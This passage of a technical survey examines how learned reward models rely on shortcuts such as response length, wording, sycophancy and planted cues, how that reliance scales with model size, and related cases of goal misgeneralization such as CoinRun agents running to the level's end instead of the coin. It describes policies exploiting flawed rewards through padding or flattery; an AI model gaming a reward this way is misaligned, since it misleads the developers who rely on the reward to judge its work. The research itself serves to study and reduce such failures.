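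Even a model that guesses gets about half the pairs right, so its elicitation is around 50% when T is near 100%. T is also an imperfect measure of what the model could already do. Clymer and colleagues found some evidence that training on the test task can teach new skills instead of drawing out existing ones.

They compared models from 3 to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy rose noticeably with size on the extreme shifts, but did not rise on average on the probing shifts. Models that did well when the subject changed could still favour disobedient answers when the prompt offered money, or accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Testing only on the extreme shifts would have suggested that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

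The errors came at least partly from pretraining. Clymer and colleagues compared each reward model with a baseline that has no preference training and chooses the response to which the pretrained model assigns higher probability. The LLaMA-30B reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of test pairs but was right on only 66%. Larger models made errors that overlapped more with the baseline's. One possible explanation is that features common in pretraining text stand out more during reward training, but Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence for it.

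Pretraining does seem to have broken ties here between rewards that fit the labels equally well, as the optimists argue, but often in favour of responses that resemble ordinary internet text. The flat trend with size also counts against the optimists' prediction that larger models rely less on shortcuts. But these models date from 2023 and cover only a tenfold range in size, so the trend may not hold for much larger ones. The test data are also imperfect, since ChatGPT wrote many of the responses. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the data sets agreed with 94% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in one set, which involved predicting which online comment had received more votes.

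Clymer and colleagues then built a benchmark from 15 shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalizes badly, and compared seven ways of training or reading a reward model. The best, Mass Mean Shift, scores a response by how closely the network's activations line up with one direction found in the training data. Its improvement over the baseline, divided by T, was 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adjusts a small number of added parameters. A method that reached T on every shift would score about 48%. Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

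Choosing between the methods by their accuracy on familiar data would have led to the wrong choice, since LoRA averaged 94% and Mass Mean Shift 86% when training and test pairs came from the same task. Results could be predicted more reliably across model sizes. Across all 69 shifts, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.95 with that of the 30-billion one, and even the 3-billion model's correlated at 0.74. An experimenter could therefore use small models to find the shifts worth testing on a large one, though this may not hold far beyond the sizes tested.

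### One network, two rewards

Later experiments with newer language models found that results under distribution shift also depend on how the reward is computed. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a head that gives the score. The implicit reward that direct preference optimization trains is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained language model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same quantity for a reference model, usually the model before training, and β is a constant. Both kinds can start from the same network and use the same preference pairs and the same loss.

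Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models using language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and several public preference collections. The two performed about equally on test pairs from the training collection, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. The explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons on pairs from other collections. The accuracy of implicit rewards dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

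Razin and colleagues identified a cause. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit rewards to favour agreement. Both scored 100% on these responses. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. A reward that had learned nothing would have scored about 50%, so the implicit rewards had learned to favour disagreement when the wording was new.

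Razin and colleagues' explanation is that an implicit reward is tied to particular words. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, often its synonyms. A reward head takes the network's internal state as input, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states. For a simplified case with one-word responses and a frozen network, they prove that the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words not seen in training, however long training continues.

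They then trained both kinds of reward on ordinary data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same collection, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
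| Mathematics | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

If meaning is the human-relevant feature and wording is the shortcut, the implicit rewards rely on the shortcut more. This is evidence against the argument that a good pretrained representation is enough, because both rewards started from the same representation. A reward can fail to use information in the network's representation just because of how developers extract the reward from it.

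However, explicit rewards trained on chat did worse than implicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Explicit rewards trained on mathematics were at chance on chat and code. If the mathematics labels had selected a general concept of a good response, some of the accuracy on mathematics should have carried over. The models were small, and the experiment measured accuracy without training policies, so it doesn't show how much damage either kind of reward would do in use.

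The Hamiltonian cycle results helped rule out another explanation, that implicit rewards lag because the model has to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. The implicit reward model recognised correct cycles in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not produce a single correct cycle.

### Adding a reason to each label

A sentence explaining the preference can separate the feature from the shortcut when labels alone can't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every training pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large box. The simulated test swaps the colours, so a reward based on colour leads the arm to pick the wrong box.

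Their method adds a short reason to the label, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ. The method then splits the network's representation of a movement, φ, into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder.

The training loss pushes the reward model to explain the person's choice using the part along ψ. One version also penalizes any difference between the rewards that the remainder gives the two movements. The representation can still contain colour, but the loss discourages the model from using it to explain the choice. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods under distribution shift, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks.

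These are best cases from simulation. The reasons also complicate any test of whether scale alone is enough. If a larger model receives reasons or written instructions that a smaller one does not, that text, rather than the model's size, may be why it relies less on the shortcut. A fair comparison would give every model the same pairs, with either the same reasons or none.

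## Measuring shortcut reliance as models grow

Optimists predict that reliance on shortcuts falls toward zero as reward models grow. It could also fall for a while and level off, or rise once models can detect subtler shortcuts. If it falls to zero, developers can wait for larger models. If it levels off, they will need conflict pairs at every size. If it rises, they will need to check each new model more closely than the last.

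### What a reliance curve plots

A reliance curve plots a reward model's reliance on one shortcut against the size of its network, with the rest of the training held fixed. Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so the useful quantity is a ratio:

ρ(N) = (average change in reward when only the shortcut changes) / (average change in reward when only the human-relevant feature changes),

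where N is the number of parameters and both averages come from counterfactual pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred words of padding add 0.3 points to the score from a 1-billion-parameter model and correctness adds 1 point. Then ρ is 0.3. In a 10-billion-parameter model, padding adds 0.45 points and correctness adds 3, so ρ is 0.15. The larger model gives more points for padding, but a wrong answer now needs about 670 words of it to match a correct one, up from about 330. A policy under optimization pressure responds to this trade-off, so the ratio is a better guide than the raw bonus.

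Accuracy can't replace this measurement, because both invented models could be right on every pair whose answers are close in length. Accuracy also rises when a larger model becomes better at judging correctness, even if its bonus for padding stays the same.

Low ability can also look like robustness. A network that can't detect a shortcut can't rely on it, and if it can't detect the human-relevant feature either, ρ is a ratio of two tiny numbers. Experimenters should therefore report the numerator and denominator separately.

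### Size, pretraining text and labels

A larger pretrained network has often been trained on more text, and developers may give it more labels because it can make use of them. If shortcut reliance falls as networks grow, the cause could be size, pretraining text or labels. Size lets a network compute harder features, pretraining text determines which concepts it has already learned, and the number of labels determines how many conflict pairs it trains on, in which the feature and the shortcut disagree. If 5% of pairs are conflict pairs, 2,000 preference pairs contain 100 of them and 200,000 contain 10,000. An experimenter who increases labels along with size could mistake the effect of the 9,900 extra conflict pairs for the effect of size.

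Separating the causes requires training reward models at every combination of network size, amount of pretraining text and number of labels. With four sizes, three amounts of text, three label counts and five random seeds per combination, that comes to 180 reward models. Most of the cost would come from pretraining the twelve networks, which is probably why researchers tend to compare networks that developers have already released.

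### Scaling laws for the true reward

The best-known scaling curves for reward models measure how much gold reward a policy gains before overoptimization sets in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, and then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. They measured the amount of optimization as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold reward followed

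R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α governs the early gains and β how quickly further optimization reverses them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak height is 1.25, and halving β doubles it. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across sizes and fit the whole effect of size with β, which fell as reward models grew. Larger reward models could therefore be optimized further before the gains reversed. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, which suggests that experimenters should focus on varying the size of the reward model.

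With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, larger models generally improved faster, but they did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving. This counts somewhat against the optimists' claim that larger models need fewer labels, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result contradicts other findings of theirs and may come from their set-up.

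Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to features that stop tracking quality outside the training data, such as length, and interpret its fall as growing robustness. But these curves may not show that reliance on shortcuts is falling, because the study measured no individual shortcut and a reward model can also earn more gold reward by copying the gold model's shortcuts. The risk of copying is greater here because the gold model and the smaller models share the GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human labels.

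*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, repeats the design with a larger gold model of 70 billion parameters. Its reward models start from Qwen3 networks of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons M runs from 600 to 300,000. The theory behind it treats the gold rewards of possible responses as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain of any policy is at most

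σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this ceiling, and only more comparisons can.

The peak gold reward followed a + b√(log M), with R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) between 0.97 and 0.99 for error-free labels. The fit was slightly looser when Bradley-Terry noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. The reward grows slowly under this formula, since √(log M) rises by only 40% when M grows five-hundredfold. A plain logarithm fits the smallest model almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

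Like the older law, this one describes gold reward and not shortcut reliance, which limits its use in the dispute over convergence. The three sizes also cover less than a sevenfold range, and they served mainly to check that one formula fits them all.

### Length in models of three sizes

Direct evidence on a named shortcut comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who also tested how well length predicts the implicit reward in direct preference optimization. They sampled responses to held-out prompts from each trained model and fitted

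log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = γ · (length of y) + error

for models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family. The left side is the implicit reward, up to a constant factor. Length explained much more of it in the 1-billion model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more, at every size, when training kept the policy closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether from its size or from a tight limit on how far it may move, falls back on simple features.

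This supports the optimists, but R² measures length's share of the variance in reward, not how strongly the reward depends on length. Suppose length contributes a variance of 1 to the reward in both a small model and a large one, while everything else contributes 1 in the small model and 9 in the large one. R² falls from 0.5 to 0.1, yet each extra word adds as much reward as before. The fall would be good news if the added variance came from accuracy and clarity, but bad news if it came from flattery. Each model also wrote its own test responses, so the range of lengths may have differed between sizes, which would affect R².

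Models may still rely on other shortcuts after developers correct for length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, overoptimization continued and may have become worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy (agreeing with the user's beliefs) and expressed confidence as the features most likely to take over when developers suppress length. Experimenters therefore need a separate curve for each shortcut they can name, because reliance on sycophancy could rise while reliance on length falls.

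### When the larger model does worse

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, compared language models on classification tasks such as predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. In one version of the training data, a language model rewrote every five-star review in formal language and every one-star review in casual language. For the ratings in between, the share of formal reviews rose with the rating. One test set kept this link between style and rating, and an "anti-test" set reversed it. A model that ignores style scores the same on both, so the difference between the scores measures reliance on the shortcut. The table shows this difference in macro F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over the classes, for some of the twelve combinations of shortcut and data set, and the last row gives the average over all twelve.

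| Shortcut | BERT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or casual style, Yelp | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Style of a famous author, Yelp | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| The word "honestly", emotion labels | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Average of twelve | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

BERT, an older and much smaller network, relied on shortcuts far more than the Llama models did. Larger Llama models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The gap was larger for Llama2-13B than for Llama2-7B in eight of the twelve combinations, clearly smaller in three and about equal in one.

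I would not read this as evidence that shortcut reliance rises with model size, because the two sizes differ by less than a factor of two and the 13B model also scored lower on most of the ordinary Yelp tests, possibly because its fine-tuning went badly. The largest gap in the study, 0.56 for the 13B model on the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews, was not statistically significant, so the scores probably varied a great deal. Comparing Llama3-8B with Llama2-7B better isolates the effect of pretraining, because the two are close in size but Llama3-8B learned from more and better text. It relied less on some shortcuts and much more on others, including formal style. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may make a model more sensitive to subtle features in general, including subtle shortcuts.

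A stronger case of reliance rising with size comes from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, the prompt gives ten bets with their outcomes and labels for whether each bet was the right decision. In all ten, good bets won and bad bets lost, so the outcome is a shortcut that agrees with the intended feature in every example. The model then judges a bet that won despite a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5. The bet loses 46.70 dollars on average, so the right answer is that it was a mistake.

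Small models scored at about chance. Beyond roughly 10²² operations of pretraining compute, many models scored below chance, because they had become able to pick up the pattern in the examples and answered according to the outcome. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then reached 100% in GPT-4. Google's PaLM models also recovered at the largest sizes. Reliance on the outcome therefore started near zero, because small models were too weak to use it, then rose with size and fell again.

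GPT-4's success is good evidence for the optimists, since none of the ten examples was a conflict case. But the question asks whether the person "made the right decision", which gives the model information that labels alone would not. A reward model trained on bare preference pairs lacks that information. On other tasks in the contest, the trend reversed in the opposite direction. On one that measured resistance to instructions hidden in a text, models improved with size up to a point and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones.

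### How much of pretraining's benefit comes from conflict pairs

The optimists also expect broader pretraining to lower shortcut reliance at a fixed model size. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani et al., 2020) separated the effects of size and pretraining text on two tasks. In the first, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences in the training data share most of their words, one usually does follow from the other. The HANS challenge set breaks this link with pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists," which does not imply "The manager saw the tourists." In the second task, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the PAWS challenge set pairs questions that have the same words in a different order.

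| Starting network | Parameters | Pretraining text | HANS accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random weights | 110 million | none | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 110 million | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 340 million | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 110 million | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 340 million | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, tripling the size of BERT added about 9 points and ten times more text added about 12. On PAWS, neither helped much.

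Of the 393,000 training examples for the first task, 727 were like those in HANS. Tu and colleagues removed these, then other examples with high word overlap in which one sentence did not follow from the other. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. The largest network with the most pretraining text held up slightly better than the others. So pretraining helped mainly by letting models learn more from the few examples that contradicted the shortcut.

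The training data for the second task had only 247 conflict examples out of 364,000, and the task was also harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, models reached only about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples, because the questions are longer and depend on small differences in grammar. The number of conflict pairs that a reward model needs probably also depends on how hard the human-relevant feature is to compute. A few hundred might be enough for politeness but far too few for the correctness of a proof.

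Training time also affects shortcut reliance. Accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, while accuracy on the challenge sets kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops when ordinary accuracy stops improving would therefore pick a model that relies on the shortcut more than necessary. Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes through the comparisons instead of one did not change the gold reward, but a change confined to rare conflict pairs might not show up in that measure.

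Tu and colleagues' networks are classifiers thousands of times smaller than the largest PaLM model, so we can infer little about current reward models from the exact numbers. The method still applies directly to reward models. An experimenter can remove the conflict pairs from the preference data in steps and plot a reliance curve at each step. If the curves for large models stay low when no conflict pairs remain, pretraining alone is supplying the right bias.

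### The same labels on different networks

Pretraining can also bias a learned reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They gave each reward model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. In an earlier comparison, one reward model ranked "Freedom" highest and another ranked "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

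Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models, where the same split appears before and after instruction tuning. They also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The bias, which they call "surprisingly durable", persisted as they varied the source and quantity of the preference data.

To compare language models of different sizes, they scored each word by

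½ (p + q) (log q − log p),

where p and q are the probabilities that a Gemma model and a Llama model give to the word. The score is positive if Llama favours the word and close to zero if neither model would say it. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Gemma models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Llama models (1 to 70 billion). The gap between the two words grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

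This is the opposite of what convergence predicts, but the score may exaggerate the trend. If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.2, the score is 0.21. If a larger pair gives it 0.8 and 0.4, the score doubles to 0.42, although Llama's probability is still twice Gemma's. The gap may therefore grow partly because larger models concentrate their probability on fewer answers. The size comparison also covers only language models, not the reward models built on them.

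Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so this bias is not a shortcut in the way that favoring longer answers is. The bias matters because ordinary preference pairs rarely address such questions, and where the labels don't determine the reward, it depends on which company's network the developer started from. A reliance curve measured within one model family can't show this dependence. An experimenter needs at least two independently pretrained families to learn whether their curves approach the same value.

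### A recent test on reward models

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured shortcut reliance in reward models without having to identify the shortcut. Their reward models score answers to questions about an image, so any reward that ignores the image relies on a shortcut in the text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three preference collections. These models averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from their own collection and 68.1% on pairs from the others.

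They then trained a second reward model on the same pairs with the images removed. When tested on the collection it was trained on, it scored only 1.2 points lower on average than the model that saw the images, so the image was almost irrelevant to choosing the preferred answer in familiar data. Length explained only part of this, because the text-only model remained accurate on pairs whose answers Li and colleagues had balanced for length. In one collection, the rejected answers were good answers with false details inserted, and those details were often unrelated to the question, which was enough to identify the rejected answers without the image.

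The text-only model can also be used to measure reliance on the text. Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that the text-only model got right and those it got wrong, then compared the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the two groups. The difference averaged 39.5 points. Some of it may come from difficulty, because pairs that one model gets wrong are likely to be harder for any model, but so large a difference would be hard to explain without heavy reliance on the text.

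Li and colleagues varied the number of training pairs from one collection and found that it was not the decisive factor. Dividing each image into more patches helped only up to a point and was not a general solution. Giving more weight in training to pairs on which the text-only model failed raised accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%. These are in effect conflict pairs, found without anyone having to label them. The result shows heavy shortcut reliance in a network of 8 billion parameters, but measuring how reliance changes with size would require the same test on networks of several sizes.

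### Why a tenfold range is not enough

Most of these comparisons cover a narrow range of model sizes. The Pythia models and the Qwen3 reward models each span a factor of about seven, and Clymer and colleagues' flat trend on probing shifts spans a factor of ten. Three invented curves show how little we can conclude about the trend from such a range. With N in billions of parameters and x = log₁₀ N, the falling curve is 0.40 × N^(−0.30), the levelling curve is 0.15 + 0.25 × N^(−0.70), and the rising curve is 0.40 − 0.31x + 0.11x². The table gives ρ for each curve, where the shortcut is a hundred words of padding.

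| Parameters | Falling curve | Levelling curve | Rising curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 billion | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The falling, levelling and rising curves never differ by more than about 0.02 up to 10 billion parameters, which is probably less than the variation between random seeds. At 1,000 billion parameters, a wrong answer needs about 2,000 words of padding to match a correct one on the falling curve, about 670 on the levelling curve and about 220 on the rising one. Researchers could therefore agree on all the measurements from small models and still give opposite advice about the large one.

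More seeds at small sizes would help little, since telling the curves apart there would take errors well below 0.01. One measurement at 100 billion parameters, with an error of 0.02, would be enough. If that costs too much, changing the labels gives some of the same information. A floor in the curve can come from the data, for instance because annotators favour the shortcut when they err. In that case, replacing the biased labels or adding conflict pairs should lower the floor at every size. If reliance comes from limited capacity, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest, the same change should help small models much more than large ones.

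Predictions should also come before the measurement. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and only then tested it at n = 60,000. To do the same for shortcut reliance, an experimenter could fit all three curves to models of up to 10 billion parameters, publish each curve's prediction for 100 billion, and then train a reward model of that size.

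## Planting a misleading feature on purpose

The shortcuts in the previous section mostly came with the data, so researchers could only estimate how well each one predicted the labels. When they plant a shortcut themselves, they know exactly how predictive it is. They can add a cue to the training data so that it accompanies the rewarded answer in, say, 90% of examples, train a model, and test whether it learned the cue or the intended feature. Repeating this at 80% and 70% shows how many examples must contradict the cue before the model learns the intended feature.

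Experimenters can also edit test responses into counterfactual pairs and have a finished reward model score them. This shows what the model relies on, but not which part of its training caused that reliance. Planting a misleading feature does show the cause, though only for the cue and training method the experimenter chose.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents play levels they have not seen before. The agent starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles, and earns a single fixed reward for collecting a coin at the far right. Because the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that heads for the coin earns exactly as much as one that heads for the end.

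*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The paper counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as goal misgeneralization, meaning that it competently pursued the wrong goal.

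*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored policies on both the true goal and the shortcut goal, in levels where the two differ. The shortcut scores suggested that policies with low true scores still had the skill to pursue the shortcut goal, although it was never used in training. Lack of ability was therefore not the main reason for their low true scores.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and varied where the coin could appear in training. When the coins were spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a test level. This supports the cautious optimists, who accept that some conflict examples are necessary. The conflict examples covered a narrow range of positions but were common, since nearly every training level had its coin short of the end.

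In CoinRun, the game itself computes the true reward, without a reward model, and the policy still learns the wrong goal. A perfect reward model would therefore not guarantee a good policy. If correctness and length always went together in training, the policy could learn to write long answers even under a reward that scored only correctness.

### Planted cues in preference comparisons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested reward models directly in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They built Confusing Minigrid, six small grid worlds that each contain a cue that usually accompanies success.

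In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in a recording walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, but the agent could settle the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the misleading feature is the goal's usual position or a key's usual colour, which holds in 90% of training environments but not in the test.

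Chen and colleagues fitted a reward model to comparisons between recorded movements, trained a policy on the learned reward, and scored the policy with the true reward. They tested ordinary preference learning against their own method, IMPEC, using the same number of comparisons for each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true reward over five random seeds for four of the tasks.

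| Task | Planted cue | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
| Lava-Position | Usual position of the goal | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |
| Fetch | Usual colour of the key | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 |
| Go to Door | Usual wall of the door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 |

The standard deviation for Lava is large because results differed across seeds. Chen and colleagues explain that results depended mostly on how often the reward model learned the shortcut, and that every method except IMPEC learned it fairly often. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

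IMPEC selects the recordings whose ranking should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, then sorts them into a complete order instead of comparing isolated pairs. Sorting 100 recordings takes at most 573 questions and yields 4,950 ranked pairs. Selecting recordings this way makes the person more likely to see ones that separate the cue from the goal. But IMPEC can choose only among existing recordings. If the agent walked straight to the goal and stopped in every recording, no ranking would reveal that still water is irrelevant.

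As Chen and colleagues say, the evidence for IMPEC is "not particularly strong". Their simulated judges made few mistakes, and all the methods did badly on Go to Door. Grid worlds also can't show whether a language model's knowledge would have favoured the goal over the cue.

### Planted cues in language-model training

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered arithmetic problems, answered questions about a document, or followed instructions such as "write exactly 2 sentences". Some patterns were irrelevant details, such as a date, that appeared only in the correct answers. Others narrowed the data, for example by keeping every correct arithmetic answer between 1 and 5. The planted pattern covered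 either 10% or 90% of the training data.

Shuieh and colleagues trained the models by direct preference optimization, by a related method called KTO, or by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the good answers. None of these trains a separate reward model. Accuracy fell sharply between the 10% and 90% conditions in one document task, in which the chosen response was always "no answer". In arithmetic, accuracy under the two preference methods stayed about the same or rose slightly. The preference methods beat supervised fine-tuning at arithmetic but did worse on most of the document tasks. Larger models may have been more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

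These results are weak evidence about reliance because Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy on the task, and a model that adds a pointless date to every correct answer loses no accuracy. The two percentages are also not counterexample fractions. Suppose only the winning answer has a date in 10% of pairs, or in 90%, and neither answer has one in the rest. In both cases the date never favours the losing answer, so the labels don't train the model to ignore it.

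In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a cue in smaller steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. They added a cue, such as a tag resembling a reference to a web index, to the factual questions only. The model earned 1 point if a second language model judged its final answer correct, and nothing otherwise.

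Yang and colleagues then gave the trained model new mathematics problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it searched the web 40.1% of the time with the web-index tag and 0.9% of the time without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would have barely revealed the shortcut.

To vary the strength, they used a different cue, an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, and changed the share of training questions with that cue that were factual. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of mathematics problems.

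| Share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual | Added searches, DeepMath | Added searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut mostly disappeared between 80% and 70%. The small values at 60% and 50% are probably noise, since models that never saw the cue in training showed differences of up to 1.8 points. But Yang and colleagues trained each model only once, for 30 steps, so some of the sharp drop could be due to chance. They leave open whether the same threshold applies to other cues or longer training.

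The threshold probably doesn't carry over to preference data. In this experiment, an unnecessary search isn't penalized if the final answer is still right, so training on mathematics problems with the cue does little to discourage searching. In preference data, a conflict pair directly raises the loss of a reward model that follows the shortcut. In the worked example with perfect signals and unlimited data, 5% conflict pairs was enough to bring the weight on length to zero.

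Yang and colleagues also found that the model picked up a planted cue only for a tool it had learned to use. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers planted code-related cues, such as a programming notebook header, in the mathematics problems, but the model then used Python on factual questions about as often with the cues as without them.

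The code cues might have been weaker, so Yang and colleagues swapped the code and search cues. Code cues on the factual questions, which the model learned well, raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. Search cues on the mathematics problems had no meaningful effect on Python use. A strong shortcut therefore needed both a tool that the model could use and a cue whose meaning suited that tool. The cue's meaning comes from pretraining, which here made a shortcut easier to learn. As with the bets in Hindsight Neglect, a more capable model might learn shortcuts that a weaker one can't use, but an experiment on one model at one size can't test this.

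The studies differ in what they train:

| Study | What it trains | Conflict examples in training |
|---|---|---|
| *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Goal Misgeneralization* | A policy, on the game's true reward | None at first, then more as coin positions vary |
| Chen and colleagues | A reward model, then a policy on the learned reward | About 10% in three of the six tasks |
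| Shuieh and colleagues | A language model, with no separate reward model | Not varied directly |
| Yang and colleagues | A policy, rewarded for correct answers | 0% to 50% of the questions with the cue |

Only Chen and colleagues train a separate reward model, and they use grid worlds. Settling the dispute over convergence requires varying both the counterexample fraction and the size of a pretrained reward model, and none of the studies does both.

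### Why an edit rarely changes only one feature

Editing test responses requires no training, but changing only one feature is hard. Suppose we want to know how much a reward model favours a positive tone. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses would be misleading if the negative ones also had more typos. It would be better to have a language model rewrite each response in the opposite tone and change nothing else, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) observed that GPT-4o nearly always fixes the typos too.

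They also showed that such side effects change the reward. They rewrote responses to reverse the tone, then again to restore it. If the rewrites had changed only the tone, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they did not.

Their solution is to rewrite twice and never use the original in the comparison. For a response y that has the attribute, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

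where R is the reward, Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that removes the attribute and Re(y, 1) is one that adds it. For a response without the attribute, the order of the two rewrites is reversed. Averaging δ over many responses gives the effect of the attribute.

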